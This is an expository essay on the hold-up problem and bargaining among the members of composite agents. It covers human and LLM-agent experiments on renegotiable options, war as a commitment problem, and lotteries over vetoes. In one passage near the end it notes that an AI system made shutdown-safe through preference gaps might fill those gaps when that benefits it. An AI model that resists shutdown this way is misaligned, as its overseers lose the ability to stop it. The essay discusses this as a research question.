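Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. Pairs played the supplier and the customer once for real money, with the cost of €8, the values of €10 and €22, and the contract price of €15. In the versions compared here, both players first decided whether to take part or sign, and either could call off the deal.

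Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, then gave the same game to language models. They used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, made by Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, and told each to maximize the profit of the firm it represented. The two models played each other in both roles, and Sol also played itself, in 96 business settings ranging from aquariums to wind farms. The percentages below are the shares of all pairs in which both parties took part and the supplier invested:

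| Contract | After the supplier's decision | Should it invest, in theory? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The customer names a price | No | 41.5% (22 of 53) | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale goes ahead at 15 | No | 23.4% (15 of 64) | 0% |
| Strict option | The customer buys at 15 or not at all | Yes | 90.9% (50 of 55) | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The customer buys at 15 or names another price | No | 67.2% (43 of 64) | 0% |

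Many people invested, contrary to the theory's prediction. Even under the fixed price, where the supplier gained nothing by investing, the supplier invested in 15 of the 46 pairs that signed. Fairness could explain some of this, since a supplier may do a good job for its own sake or hope the customer will share the benefit.

The renegotiable option raised investment from 41.5 to 67.2 percent, which is much harder to explain by people simply caring about each other's earnings. The customer is just as free to name a low price under this option as without a contract, so people with only that motive should behave the same way in both cases. Yet the renegotiable option achieved about half the improvement that the strict one did.

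Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract acted as a reference point, an idea the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore proposed in 2008. On this account, people judge what they are entitled to by the terms of their contract. The contract can't force the customer to pay 15, but a supplier who has signed an option at 15 sees an offer of 1 as an insult and may refuse it, even though refusing loses money. A customer who expects this offers more, and a supplier who expects a better offer is more willing to invest.

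The language models showed no sign of this. Suppliers invested in all 288 games with the strict option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a renegotiable option or an only suggested price of 15. Under the fixed price, every customer refused to sign. One Opus supplier with a renegotiable option predicted that the customer would decline it and offer about 0, and concluded, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt."

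Since no supplier had invested under the renegotiable option, these games couldn't show how a customer would have treated one that did. Yao and colleagues therefore asked fresh copies of the models. These customers offered at most 1 for an adapted machine worth 22, and none used the renegotiable option. Opus customers continuing a game they had already started were sometimes more generous. They offered at least 8, the cost of adapting, in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. But for each model and type of contract, adapting the machine raised the average offer by at most 1.43, far less than it cost.

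The researchers also asked copies of the models to imagine that they had adapted the machine and then been offered either 1 or half their cost. This tested the reference-point account fairly directly, because that account depends on suppliers being willing to turn down insulting offers. All 768 accepted, whether or not they had a contract that named a price.

The instruction to maximize profit might have kept suppliers from investing, so Yao and colleagues removed it, but investment did not change. It also did not change when they described the rules in ordinary business language without payoff formulas, left out the statement that the deal was a one-off, stopped asking for written reasons, or had the models act through software tools. A third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved in much the same way. Across these variants, only 2 of the 5,194 suppliers that reached the decision without a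 strict option or fixed price invested. One expected the customer to pay the full 22, and the other expected the customer to use the option. Both accepted an offer of 1.

The models also didn't seem to follow a rule that options protect investments. In one game with different numbers, adapting the machine cost 30 and the option price was 21, so a supplier who invested and made the sale would lose 9. Of 185 suppliers facing prices that made investing a mistake, 184 declined to invest.

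In another set of games, the supplier named the final price instead of the customer. Without a contract, all 192 suppliers invested, asked for 21 or 22, and got it. With the renegotiable option, none invested. A customer facing an adapted machine could insist on paying only 15, which would leave the supplier with 7. A supplier who left the machine unadapted could ask for nearly 10 and keep it all. The contract did harm here because it limited what suppliers could earn from an adapted machine but not from an unadapted one. Similarly, if a composite agent limits the future share of a member who would otherwise have had the stronger position and been happy to contribute, that member may no longer contribute.

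### Entitlement or enforcement

A sense of entitlement can partly substitute for enforcement. If everyone knows that Ben will refuse any share below 5 sacks, even when refusing hurts him, Ada has a good reason to offer him 5. His threat to veto the division becomes credible, so he can risk planting his seed. The laboratory results suggest that a written figure can help create this resolve in people, but it was far from reliable, since there was still no investment in about a third of the pairs with a renegotiable option.

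Stubbornness can also discourage investment and delay agreement. Pei and Vairo model a buyer and a seller who can each build a reputation for never changing their price. If the benefit of a cost-saving technology is large enough, the seller sometimes fails to adopt it, and the two can waste time in a standoff, even though the buyer can't see whether the seller adopted it. Members could have similar trouble if each felt entitled to more than the others would give them.

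The comparison between people and models is limited because the human results come from a separate study with different incentives, and the models acted as sales and procurement agents in every version. The models played one game, could not talk freely to each other and faced a single final offer. Yao and colleagues say renegotiable contracts might become useful again in repeated relationships, where reputation matters. They also cite laboratory work in which promises and threats reduced hold-up between people, and a sense of fairness made the promises more believable.

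Those limits matter for composite agents, whose members usually go on dealing with each other. Klein and colleagues observe that businesses often rely on the prospect of future trade to deter their partners from cheating, since going to court is expensive. If Ada cheats Ben over this harvest, he can veto next year's field. That threat is more effective the more the next field is worth to Ada. It is least effective when this acquisition is the last big one or will leave her able to manage without him.

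Still, it is risky to assume that members will honor a figure just because they once agreed on it. A composite agent made of people might get some protection from such an agreement, but one made of models like these would probably get none in a one-off deal. The strict option worked for both people and models because the rules of the game made any other sale impossible. Outside the experiments, members would need some way to rule out a later bargain that they would both want to make.

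## Checking whether new resources change who can demand what

Even a guarantee of 5 sacks from the new field would not protect Ben's share of the harvest from the old fields. Suppose Ada will manage the new field, and it contains the spring that waters the rest of the farm. Once she controls the water, she can ask for more of the old fields' harvest. An acquisition can therefore reopen bargains that the members have already settled, even if they divide the new gains fairly.

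Members A, B and C hold 40, 30 and 30 units. Each contributes 10 to an acquisition that yields 90, and a reliable agreement gives each of them 30 of the 90. For simplicity, they borrow their contributions and repay them at the end. But suppose the acquisition also lets A keep 85 of the old 100 units without a deal, and the three then split the remaining 15 equally.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
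| Holds now | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Share of the old 100 afterwards | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of the gains | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Contribution | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Ends with | 110 | 25 | 25 |

B expects to lose 25 from its existing holdings and would have to contribute 10, so it would need a share of at least 35 to consent. It would get only 30. B and C veto the acquisition, and A stays at 40. If the existing holdings had been safe, A would have finished with 60 and the others with 50 each.

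A could try to win B and C over by offering them more of the gains. If they got 35 each, they would break even, and A would still finish with 100. This works because the acquisition is so productive. If it yielded only 70, and A could then take all of the old 100, B and C would need 40 each, or 80 in total, to break even. The 70 would not cover that, even though the group would come out 40 ahead. B and C would also have to believe that a member strong enough to take their old holdings would leave their new ones alone.

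### When strength grows gradually

Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in the context of war. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that repeatedly divide a territory, where the land each state holds determines how well it would do in a later war. In each period, state 1 proposes a division and state 2 either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes all the territory permanently, but the fighting harms both sides.

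State 1's share of the land in period $t$ is $x_t$. Its chance of winning a war is $p(x_{t-1})$, which depends on the land it held one period earlier. It demands as much as state 2 will tolerate, which is the $x_t$ that solves this equation:

$$\frac{1-p(x_{t-1})}{1-\delta}-c_2 \;=\; u_2(1-x_t)+\delta\left(\frac{1-p(x_t)}{1-\delta}-c_2\right)$$

The left side is state 2's expected payoff from fighting now, which is its chance of winning times the value of holding the whole territory forever, minus the cost of war $c_2$. The right side is its expected payoff from giving in. It keeps its remaining land for one period, which is worth $u_2(1-x_t)$, and then faces the same choice with different odds. The weight it puts on the next period relative to this one is $\delta$, which is between 0 and 1.

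Fearon proved that if the odds change continuously, so that a small transfer of land never causes a large change in them, state 1 can always find a demand that balances the two sides. War then never breaks out, even though state 1 cannot promise to stop asking for more.

In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and state 1's share grows by $c_2(1-\delta)^2$ every period. Suppose the states start with half each, $\delta$ is 0.9, and a war would cost state 2 as much as losing the use of the whole territory for two periods ($c_2 = 2$). State 1 then takes 2 percent of the territory each period, and after 25 periods state 2 no longer exists. State 2 accepts each loss because none is large enough on its own to justify a war.

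If land had no effect on the odds of winning a war, state 1 would immediately demand 70 percent of the land and stay there. When land does improve those odds, state 2 is more reluctant to give any up, so state 1 takes ten periods to reach 70 percent and then goes beyond it. Judged from the start, both paths are worth exactly as much to state 2 as fighting immediately, so in this model state 1 gets the entire gain from avoiding war.

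Fearon found that whether one side is eliminated depends on how much a small advantage in land changes the odds of winning when the two sides are nearly equal. If a small advantage greatly improves a state's odds, the larger side gradually takes all or almost all of the territory. This can happen even when the side that starts with less land makes every proposal. If a small advantage matters little, concessions lead from almost any starting point to a stable and roughly equal division, because the side giving up land keeps enough strength to resist further demands.

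By analogy, a composite agent should worry more about an acquisition when small advantages build on themselves. For example, a partner who gets slightly more of the votes, and can use them to get still more, is a bigger danger than one who gets slightly more grain each year and may never be able to use it against the other partner.

### When strength jumps

Bargaining can break down if a small transfer causes a sudden change in strength. Fearon's example is a river between two states, each of which can defend its own bank. Suppose each state holds half the land, state 1 would win a war with a probability of 0.6, and either state would be certain to win if it gained a foothold across the river. Let $\delta$ be 0.9 again, and let a war cost each side half a period's use of the territory. With one period's use of all the land counted as 1, the possible outcomes are worth:

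| Outcome | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps half forever | 5 | 5 |
| War now | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| A lasting 60–40 division | 6 | 4 |
| State 2 gives up any land across the river | At least 9.5 | At most 0.5 |

State 1 would rather fight than keep half, and both would rather have the 60–40 division than fight. But the extra tenth would give state 1 its foothold, and in the next period it would demand everything. State 2 knows this, so it goes to war. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to a fight but one of them can't be trusted to keep it. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) gives a state's first nuclear weapon as another example of a jump in strength.

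In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump in a state's chance of winning can lead to war if the states care enough about the future. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces this to the assumption that war causes only a one-time loss, which is negligible next to an endless stream of benefits. Powell assumes instead that war destroys a fraction $d$ of everything the winner will ever get. For very patient states, war is then certain only if the chance of winning shifts by more than $d/(1-d)$. If war destroys a fifth of the value, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points, which few rivers or mountain passes could cause.

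Powell's general condition for a breakdown is

$$\delta M_1(t+1)-M_1(t)\;>\;B-\left[M_1(t)+M_2(t)\right]$$

where $B$ is the value of everything the two sides have to divide, now and later, and $M_i(t)$ is what side $i$ can secure by force at time $t$. The left side measures how much stronger side 1 is about to become. The right side is what the two would save by not fighting. When the growth in strength exceeds the saving, side 1 cannot promise enough to keep side 2 from attacking first, because it will never settle for less than it can take. Powell shows that this one condition covers wars to stop a rival's rise, wars over the advantage of striking first, and wars over land that brings strength.

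Similar reasoning explains the veto by B and C, although they are two of the three members and can refuse without a fight. The acquisition would add 90 units to the old 100, for a total of 190. A could secure 115 of these, comprising 85 old units and its agreed 30 new ones. That leaves 75 for B and C, who need 80 between them to recover their holdings and contributions. Even if A let them have all 15 units still open to bargaining, each would end up with 27.5 and vote no. Only promises that reduce A's 115 could help.

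### Why a veto protects better than a threat of war

State 2 gradually loses its land because it can refuse a demand only by starting a war. B can keep its 30 units by voting no. Fearon conjectures that if both states had to agree to any change, every division that neither would fight to overturn could last indefinitely, because the side that stood to lose from a proposal could block it.

That protection covers only changes that need B's consent, and A's new strength in the example is the ability to keep 85 units without anyone's consent. Once A has that ability, B can veto the next joint project but can't get its old holdings back. The vote on the acquisition may be B's last chance to protect those holdings.

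Acquiring resources in stages can help if each stage needs a fresh vote. Suppose the members split the acquisition into ten equal parts, each of which gives every member a net gain of 2. The first six don't help A take anything, but each of the last four lets A take 6.25 of the old holdings of B and the same amount from C. In a single vote on all ten, B and C would refuse and no one would gain anything. With separate votes, they would approve the first six and reject the rest. Each member would gain 12, so the group would get 36 of the possible 60.

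For this to work, B must look beyond the next vote. If the sixth stage would give A enough control to go ahead with the rest alone, B must stop after the fifth. If the loss of 25 is spread evenly over the ten stages, B loses 2.5 and gains 2 at each stage, so it should refuse the first. A member that dismisses net losses of half a unit as too small to argue about could give up its bargaining position much as state 2 does, even though it, unlike state 2, could refuse without starting a war.

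Expanding in stages helps little when a jump in what one person can demand can't be split into smaller steps. Ada and Ben can plant the new field one row at a time, but Ada can't take over the spring gradually.

### Strong members that block growth

A strong member can also veto an acquisition if it expects to become weaker as a result. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2002) asks why rulers reject policies that would make their countries much richer. By Coase's reasoning, they should allow the growth and take a share of it. Acemoglu argues that neither the ruler nor the citizens can make the promises this would require. Citizens can't rely on a ruler who stays in power not to take more later, and a ruler who steps down in return for regular payments can't make them keep paying. Private parties could go to court, but no outside authority can enforce a promise against whoever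 controls the state.

In his model, a ruler can tax away everything that citizens produce for the open market. Citizens expect to lose it all, so they switch to less productive work that the ruler can't tax. The ruler is left with only the country's income from natural resources. Both sides would be better off if the ruler capped the tax, or resigned in exchange for slightly more than that income. If either side could make a binding promise, they would reach the most productive outcome no matter who held power. If neither can, and past behavior has no effect on later dealings, citizens keep doing the less productive work. Repeated dealings can help, because a ruler who seizes everything today loses the taxes that citizens would have paid later.

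Acemoglu argues that this is common in practice. He cites incomes per person of $12,152 in South Korea and $1,183 in North Korea. He writes that North Korea's leaders may once have believed in their policies, but that these had clearly failed by the 1990s at the latest. In his view, the leaders kept them because change would have threatened their position. He also points to research on elites that block new technologies for fear of losing power.

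A member's fear of losing its position can also push the agent it belongs to into an action that wastes resources. Powell describes a country with two factions, where the one in power decides whether to go to war. Suppose that faction gets 80 percent of whatever the country has if it stays in power and 20 percent if it doesn't. Its chance of staying is 50 percent in peacetime but 90 percent after a victory. The country has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and war destroys a tenth of the territory's value.

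With those numbers, the faction can expect 0.53 of the territory's value from fighting, but only 0.50 if the enemy hands over the entire territory without a fight. It therefore goes to war, although a single ruler with no rivals would have taken the land. So when one member of a composite agent is unusually keen on an acquisition, the others might ask whether it wants the resources or the stronger position that comes with them.

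Acemoglu cites the political scientist Barry Weingast, who interprets the Missouri Compromise of 1820 as a promise by Northerners not to try to abolish slavery in the South. When the United States went to war with Mexico in 1846, the likely gain of territory reopened the question of slavery, because new states would bring new votes in Congress. The proposed Wilmot Proviso would have banned slavery from any land taken in the war. The Whig party's Northern and Southern wings disagreed about this, and many Whigs from both settled on the slogan "No Territory", since without new land they would have nothing to fight over.

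The parallel is loose. Many Whigs also thought the war was unjust, and the party failed to stop the country from taking California and New Mexico in 1848. Congress then spent much of the next two years in a bitter dispute over slavery there. Enslaved people had the most at stake, but none of these bargains gave them a vote, so they had no veto to protect them.

### How reliable a guarantee has to be

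If A promised to leave the old holdings alone, B would want to know how likely A was to keep its word. B ends up with 50 if A keeps the promise, 25 if A breaks it, and 30 if B votes no. If B cares only about its average outcome, it should consent when the promise has at least a 20 percent chance of holding. If B is risk-averse, with the logarithmic utility used earlier, it needs a chance of about 26 percent, and real people may need a much higher one.

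Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested a simplified version of Acemoglu's model on 160 students at a university in Argentina. One player in each pair, the citizen, chose how hard to work, and the other, the ruler, could tax the proceeds. The instructions called them only player 1 and player 2. The ruler first promised a tax and, once the citizen had chosen an effort level, might be free to change it. The ruler could instead give up the power to tax in return for a payment that the citizen had promised. The experimenters varied how likely these promises were to be binding:

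| Chance that a promise binds | Total payoff predicted | Total payoff observed | Rulers who gave up power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for either player | 1.00 | 1.51 | 10% |
| 25% for the ruler | 1.88 | 1.53 | 4% |
| 75% for the ruler | 2.50 | 1.96 | 3% |
| 100% for the citizen, none for the ruler | 2.50 | 2.01 | 51% |

In theory, a guarantee with a 25 percent chance of holding should have nearly doubled the total, but it made no significant difference. Only large increases in that chance did, raising the total by roughly 30 percent. The weak guarantee had little effect partly because players already cooperated more than the theory predicted when promises meant nothing, perhaps out of generosity. With stronger guarantees, citizens worked less than predicted.

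The version in which only the citizen could make a binding promise is especially relevant to strong members that block growth. A ruler who gave up power could rely completely on the promised payment. Pairs in which the ruler gave up power earned 2.48 on average, close to the maximum of 2.5, and the ruler got 1.19. Pairs in which the ruler kept power earned about 1.52, and the ruler got about 1.02. Even so, almost half of the rulers kept power. Members may hold on to a strong position when a guaranteed payment would serve them better, although a few rounds with a stranger are weak evidence of how more experienced people would act.

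### When the future matters more

Expecting to deal with each other again can discourage members from cheating, but it also gives them more to lose if bargaining power shifts. If Ben and Ada were going to sell the farm next year, Ben wouldn't care much who controlled the spring.

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested this with a game in which player A repeatedly offers player B a share of a resource worth 1 per round. If B rejects an offer, a lottery gives one of them the whole resource for all remaining rounds, and each pays 0.2. A's chance of winning the lottery is 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in every later one, so B is strong at first and then weak. The probability that the game continued after each round was 0.3 for one group of 36 people and 0.7 for another group of 36.

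When the probability of another round is 0.7, B should reject any first offer, even an offer of the whole resource. The lottery is worth 2.13 to B in the first round. Accepting the whole resource gives B 1 immediately, but A will offer only 0.24 in each later round, for an expected total of 1.56. When the probability is 0.3, the later rounds in which B is weak may well never happen, and B should accept an offer of 0.73.

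The players moved in the predicted direction after some practice. These are the results from the second time through the experiment:

| First-round offers to B | Rejected when the game was likely to continue | Rejected when it was likely to end |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of at least 0.7 | 61% | 35% |

The difference was highly significant for generous offers, but the evidence was weaker for all offers (p = 0.08). Behavior was still far from the theory, under which the first column would be 100 percent. The first time through, the two groups rejected almost the same share of all offers, so people seem to have needed experience to see the danger.

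Patient members should be easier to hold to an agreement, but they also have more reason to veto an acquisition that leaves their position unprotected.

### Protecting what members already hold

The most direct remedy for a shift in strength is to prevent it. Chadefaux notes that in most models states can bargain over land or money but not over the sources of strength. In his model they can do both, and he proves that large and rapid shifts then never lead to war between two states. The rising state gives up some of its future strength now, so the declining state no longer has to rely on the rising state's promises.

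States do make deals like this, such as pulling troops back from borders and creating demilitarized zones. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five countries and, according to Chadefaux, involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. After the Second World War, France and Germany put their coal and steel production under a common authority so that neither could quietly prepare for another war, while both economies could keep growing.

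In the three-member example, A can keep 85 of the old units, perhaps because it controls essential equipment. If the members put part of that equipment under joint control before the acquisition, and A could then keep only 55, the three would split the other 45 along with the new units. B and C would each end up with 35, so they would vote yes if they could see the change beforehand. A would end up with 90, compared with 40 if they refuse.

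Chadefaux also identifies situations in which this remedy can fail:

- **The source of strength is valuable in itself.** Scrapping a warship costs its owner little except strength, but giving up land or money also means giving up whatever they provide. If the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does, it may refuse to sacrifice enough today.
- **The source of strength can't be divided.** A state may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that it becomes the one in danger.
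- **There is a third party.** A state that disarms to reassure one neighbor also becomes weaker against another, and may prefer to fight the first.

The third problem matters for any agent with more than two members. If A gives control of the equipment to B alone, C may fear B instead. Joint control avoids this only if A and B can't team up against C, and Chadefaux leaves such alliances out of his model.

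Some kinds of strength are also hard to hand over. Chadefaux mentions training, morale and experience, though he argues that states can usually compensate for them by giving up more weapons or territory. The members of a single agent may have less to trade. If A becomes stronger because it learns how everything works, the others can't take that knowledge away, and they may have to learn it too before they consent.

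An advance agreement therefore has to cover both the new gains and what each member will keep of its existing resources, veto and influence over decisions. Where possible, it should also change what the members are able to do, so that those terms are harder to break. Ada could promise never to use the spring against Ben, but he would be safer if, before planting, they laid a separate pipe to his fields with a valve that only he could close.

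## Choosing a rule for dividing the gains in advance

Even after Ben has his own pipe to the spring, he and Ada still have to settle how to divide the new harvest. This should be fairly easy if they can list everything the field might produce, because many divisions would satisfy them both.

The same goes for A, B and C, who would each contribute 10 to an acquisition that yields 90. If their old holdings are safe, each will consent to any share of at least 10. That leaves 60 of the 90 to divide however they like. A could have 70 and the others 10 each, or everyone could have 30, and nobody would have a reason to veto. Without an agreement, the group loses a gain of 60 because B and C each expect to end up 1 unit short.

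There are several ways to make up that unit. The table shows what each member would gain, after subtracting its contribution, if everyone kept to the agreement:

| Agreement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with bargaining afterwards | +62 | −1 | −1 |
| One third each | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| At least 10 each, with bargaining over the rest | +55.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 |
| A pays the others 2 each now, with bargaining afterwards | +58 | +1 | +1 |
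| A lottery in which one member wins all 90 | +80 or −10 | +80 or −10 | +80 or −10 |

### What each kind of agreement asks of the members

Fixed shares require very little foresight. B doesn't have to guess who will be strong later or exactly how much the acquisition will yield, as long as a third of the yield is likely to cover the 10 that B puts in. Fixed shares protect members who would otherwise bargain from a weak position, but they don't protect anyone from a small yield. If the acquisition yielded 24 instead of 90, each member would get 8 and lose 2.

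Fixed shares can also discourage effort. Suppose A could add 12 units to the yield by doing extra work that costs it 6. With a one-third share, A would get only 4 of the 12, so it would not do the work.

The effects build up if the members keep the same shares for years. In *When is fair sharing optimal?*, Zick studies groups that permanently fix how they share revenue at the start. Each member works with what it received in the previous round, so a member that takes too large a share can end up poorer by leaving its partners too little to work with. If Ben's share is too small to buy seed, there will be less grain for Ada to take a share of next year. Zick finds that no member regrets the original agreement if the utility function meets two conditions. It must be concave, so that a mixture of two sets of resources is worth at least the average of their values, and multiplying all the resources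 by some factor must multiply their value by at least as much.

A guaranteed minimum leaves more to later bargaining, and its effect depends on whether it is paid even if the later talks fail. Suppose B and C are owed 10 each in that case. A can still keep 63 without a deal, so only 7 units depend on cooperation. The three split those equally, which gives B and C 12.3 each. But if the promise is only that any final deal will include at least 10 for everyone, B and C would get nothing if the talks failed. They would then get exactly 10 in the deal and break even.

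To offer a minimum, the members need to know the lowest yield they might get. Three guarantees of 10 cannot all be met in a year that produces 24. A may prefer a guaranteed minimum to equal shares because it keeps most of the advantage it expects to have later, while B and C are protected only against the worst results.

Shares that depend on events can spread the risk of a bad year. Suppose the acquisition is equally likely to yield 150 or 30, and B dislikes risk much more than A does. They could agree to the following:

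| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a yield of 150 | 65 | 35 | 50 |
| Share of a yield of 30 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 | 30 |

B gets 5 units less on average than it would with equal shares, and in return it gains even in a bad year. A loses 5 units in a bad year and gets more on average.

This form is the most demanding for the members, who have to think of the relevant events beforehand and later agree on which one happened. If only A can measure the yield, B needs some way to check A's report. Rachmilevitch (2012) adds in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* that such contracts may be complicated and costly, and that they take effect only once the uncertainty is over. They don't protect a member if talks break down before then. For that protection, the members would need to agree on what each gets in the meantime.

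A could also pay the others now. B and C each expect to lose 1, so a payment of 2 is enough, and it is small next to A's gain of 62. Because B would already have the money, it wouldn't have to trust a promise about the future division, but it would still have to forecast the later bargain correctly. If B would get only 5 of the 90 instead of 9, the 2 units wouldn't cover its loss. A also needs to make sure that B can't take the payment and then vote no.

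The member who stands to gain most may not have enough money to pay the others. The Centre for Decision Research and Experimental Economics in Nottingham describes this problem in connection with an experiment by Maria Montero and colleagues. When heirs divide an estate or partners dissolve a business, some of the assets can't be split, and whoever takes the better ones may not have the cash to compensate the other fully. They could sell everything and divide the money equally, but the sale might bring in very little.

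When members can't divide a gain, they can use a lottery to divide the chance of getting it. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who disagree about going to the park or the movies and toss a coin, or let the weather decide. If A, B and C care only about their average gain, each will consent to a lottery for the whole 90 as long as its own chance of winning is at least one in nine.

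With equal chances, B would finish with 110 if it won and 20 if it lost. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, this gamble is worth as much to B as a certain 35.3, which is better than its current 30 but far worse than the 50 it would have with a fixed third. So if the yield can be divided, risk-averse members should divide it. Rachmilevitch also notes that bargainers may have no way to randomize, or may consider some issues too important to gamble on. And the losers may try to renege after the draw.

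### Using a lottery to give up vetoes

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell use a lottery to divide up vetoes instead of resources. Their example has two people sharing a pizza, who value the toppings as follows:

| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Value to David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David sometimes get a chance to swap their pizza for another, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they can get stuck with mushroom in some cases and anchovy in others, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

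Suppose they will get one chance to swap, with equal odds of having mushroom and being offered anchovy, or having anchovy and being offered pepperoni. If both use their vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. If they agree beforehand not to veto, they end up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. The agreement replaces mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy the same, so each of them gains 0.5 on average.

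This simple deal fails if one of them would have to give way much more often. Suppose they will have anchovy, with a chance of pepperoni, three times out of four. David would usually be the one to give way, and he would refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize. As soon as the two sign, a draw decides whether each of them loses the relevant veto. Here John could give up his veto for certain, while David has a one-in-three chance of losing his:

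| | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| John gives up his, and David has a one-in-three chance of losing his | 2.75 | 1.50 |

The one-in-three chance keeps the likelihood of ending up with anchovy at three quarters, the same as without an agreement. The only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom in the remaining quarter. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a group in a position like this can always find such probabilities. Starting from no waivers, it can raise one member's probability of waiving to 1 and then adjust the other's until the two effects on the likelihood of anchovy cancel out.

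If both lose their vetoes, the pair ranks every topping, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and behaves like a single agent with one set of preferences. Wentworth's earlier model didn't show this because it left out contracts. The result also affects Elliott Thornley's proposal to make an AI system safe to shut down by using gaps in its preferences, because the system may not keep those gaps if it benefits from filling them.

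Wentworth and Lorell deliberately keep the argument informal and point out several limits, including that the members in their model plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they vote on a swap. That makes sense if a designer, or a process such as evolution, sets up the agreement for shortsighted members. Members who always plan ahead might accept mushroom if they expected to meet a vegetarian who would trade sausage for it. Mushroom would become less valuable to them as time ran out, or if they learned that vegetarians were rare. An agreement for such members would need rules for how the vetoes change with time and new information, which would make it harder to write, just as making shares depend on events does.

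Differing beliefs can rule out every version of the deal. If John expects the two situations to be equally common, he needs David to have at least a 1 in 2 chance of losing his veto. If David expects to have anchovy nine times out of ten, he will accept no more than a 2 in 9 chance. No probability suits both, because each expects to give way more than the other. A side bet on which situation comes up could help, but they would need something else to bet with.

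Even if John and David have the same beliefs, they may fail to agree on what David's chance of losing his veto should be. In the example where anchovy comes up three times in four, both gain if that chance is between 1 in 6 and 2 in 3, but John would like it to be near the top of that range and David near the bottom. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this bargaining problem remains, and that the group can still miss out on the gains if bargaining breaks down.

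The lottery also has to bind David and John after the draw, because one of them will wish he hadn't signed. If David keeps his veto, the pair will always end up with anchovy, and John would have been better off without the agreement. If David loses his veto, he is the one who would have been better off not signing.

### How the order of bargaining changes the result

David and John need a rule for picking a number from the range that suits both. The Nash bargaining solution would give David a 5 in 12 chance of losing his veto, while a rule that makes their gains equal would give him a 1 in 3 chance. There may be little reason to prefer one rule to the other in a single bargain, but the difference between them is important when more opportunities will come up later.

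Take the person whose mind has a part that cares about a career and a part that cares about music. Call their gains $u_1$ and $u_2$, and suppose they have no way to pay each other. An opportunity available now would let them have any gains with $u_1+u_2\le 10$. A bigger one next year would let them have any total gains, including this year's, with

$$u_1+2u_2\le 30$$

The later resources suit the career part better, so each unit of gain for music uses up as much as two for the career.

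If the two parts wait and bargain over everything at once, the Nash solution maximizes $u_1u_2$, which gives 15 to the career and 7.5 to music. If they bargain now over the small opportunity, they get 5 each, and those gains become the fallbacks for next year. Next year's bargain then maximizes

$$(u_1-5)(u_2-5)$$

under the limit of 30. The 5 units each already has use up 15 of that 30, and the solution splits the other 15 equally. The career's 7.5 brings it to 12.5. Music's 7.5 is worth only 3.75 to it, because its gains use up twice as much, so it ends up with 8.75.

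| Rule | One bargain over everything | Two bargains |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining solution | 15 and 7.5 | 12.5 and 8.75 |
| Equal gains | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

Under the Nash rule, the musical part wants to settle the small matter quickly, while the career part wants to wait and may veto an opportunity that would benefit both. If the career part accepts 5 now, it will have 2.5 less next year. If it refuses, the person might lose the bigger opportunity and be left with nothing. But if the career part cares only about its average gain, it should still refuse unless the chance of losing the bigger opportunity is more than 1 in 3.

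If the two parties divide gains equally, they can settle the small matter now. Each gets 5 this year and 5 more next year, and keeps the first 5 if next year's opportunity disappears. Neither can improve its final share by delaying or hurrying the first agreement, although either may have other reasons to do so, such as impatience or an expected change in bargaining strength.

In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) considered bargainers who settle a smaller problem first and use the result as their fallback in a larger one. He required that they reach the same outcome as if they had gone straight to the larger problem. He showed that, with some basic conditions added, only rules that divide gains in the same proportions in every bargain meet this requirement. The best-known of these rules divides gains equally, but the proportions could also be two to one.

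The members may not even know whether the bigger opportunity will come. Rachmilevitch studies bargainers in this position who want a temporary agreement to raise their fallbacks in case talks break down. If that agreement would affect the final outcome, they may refuse it for strategic reasons. Under the Nash rule, the career and musical parts can't avoid this problem. To leave the result of the small bargain unchanged, a temporary agreement must give them equal amounts, but to leave the result of the large bargain unchanged, it must give the career part twice as much as the musical part. Rachmilevitch proved that, under a few weak conditions, a harmless temporary agreement is always possible only if gains are divided in fixed proportions.

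### When more options leave a member worse off

The Nash rule can lead a member to veto an expansion even when there is only one bargain and everyone can foresee the outcome. In an example from *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017), two parties would get 0.7 each. If they gain new options without losing any old ones, the solution changes to 0.8 for one and 0.65 for the other. The second party is worse off, so a member who expected this loss would veto the acquisition that created the new options, even though the later bargaining would be costless, honest and efficient.

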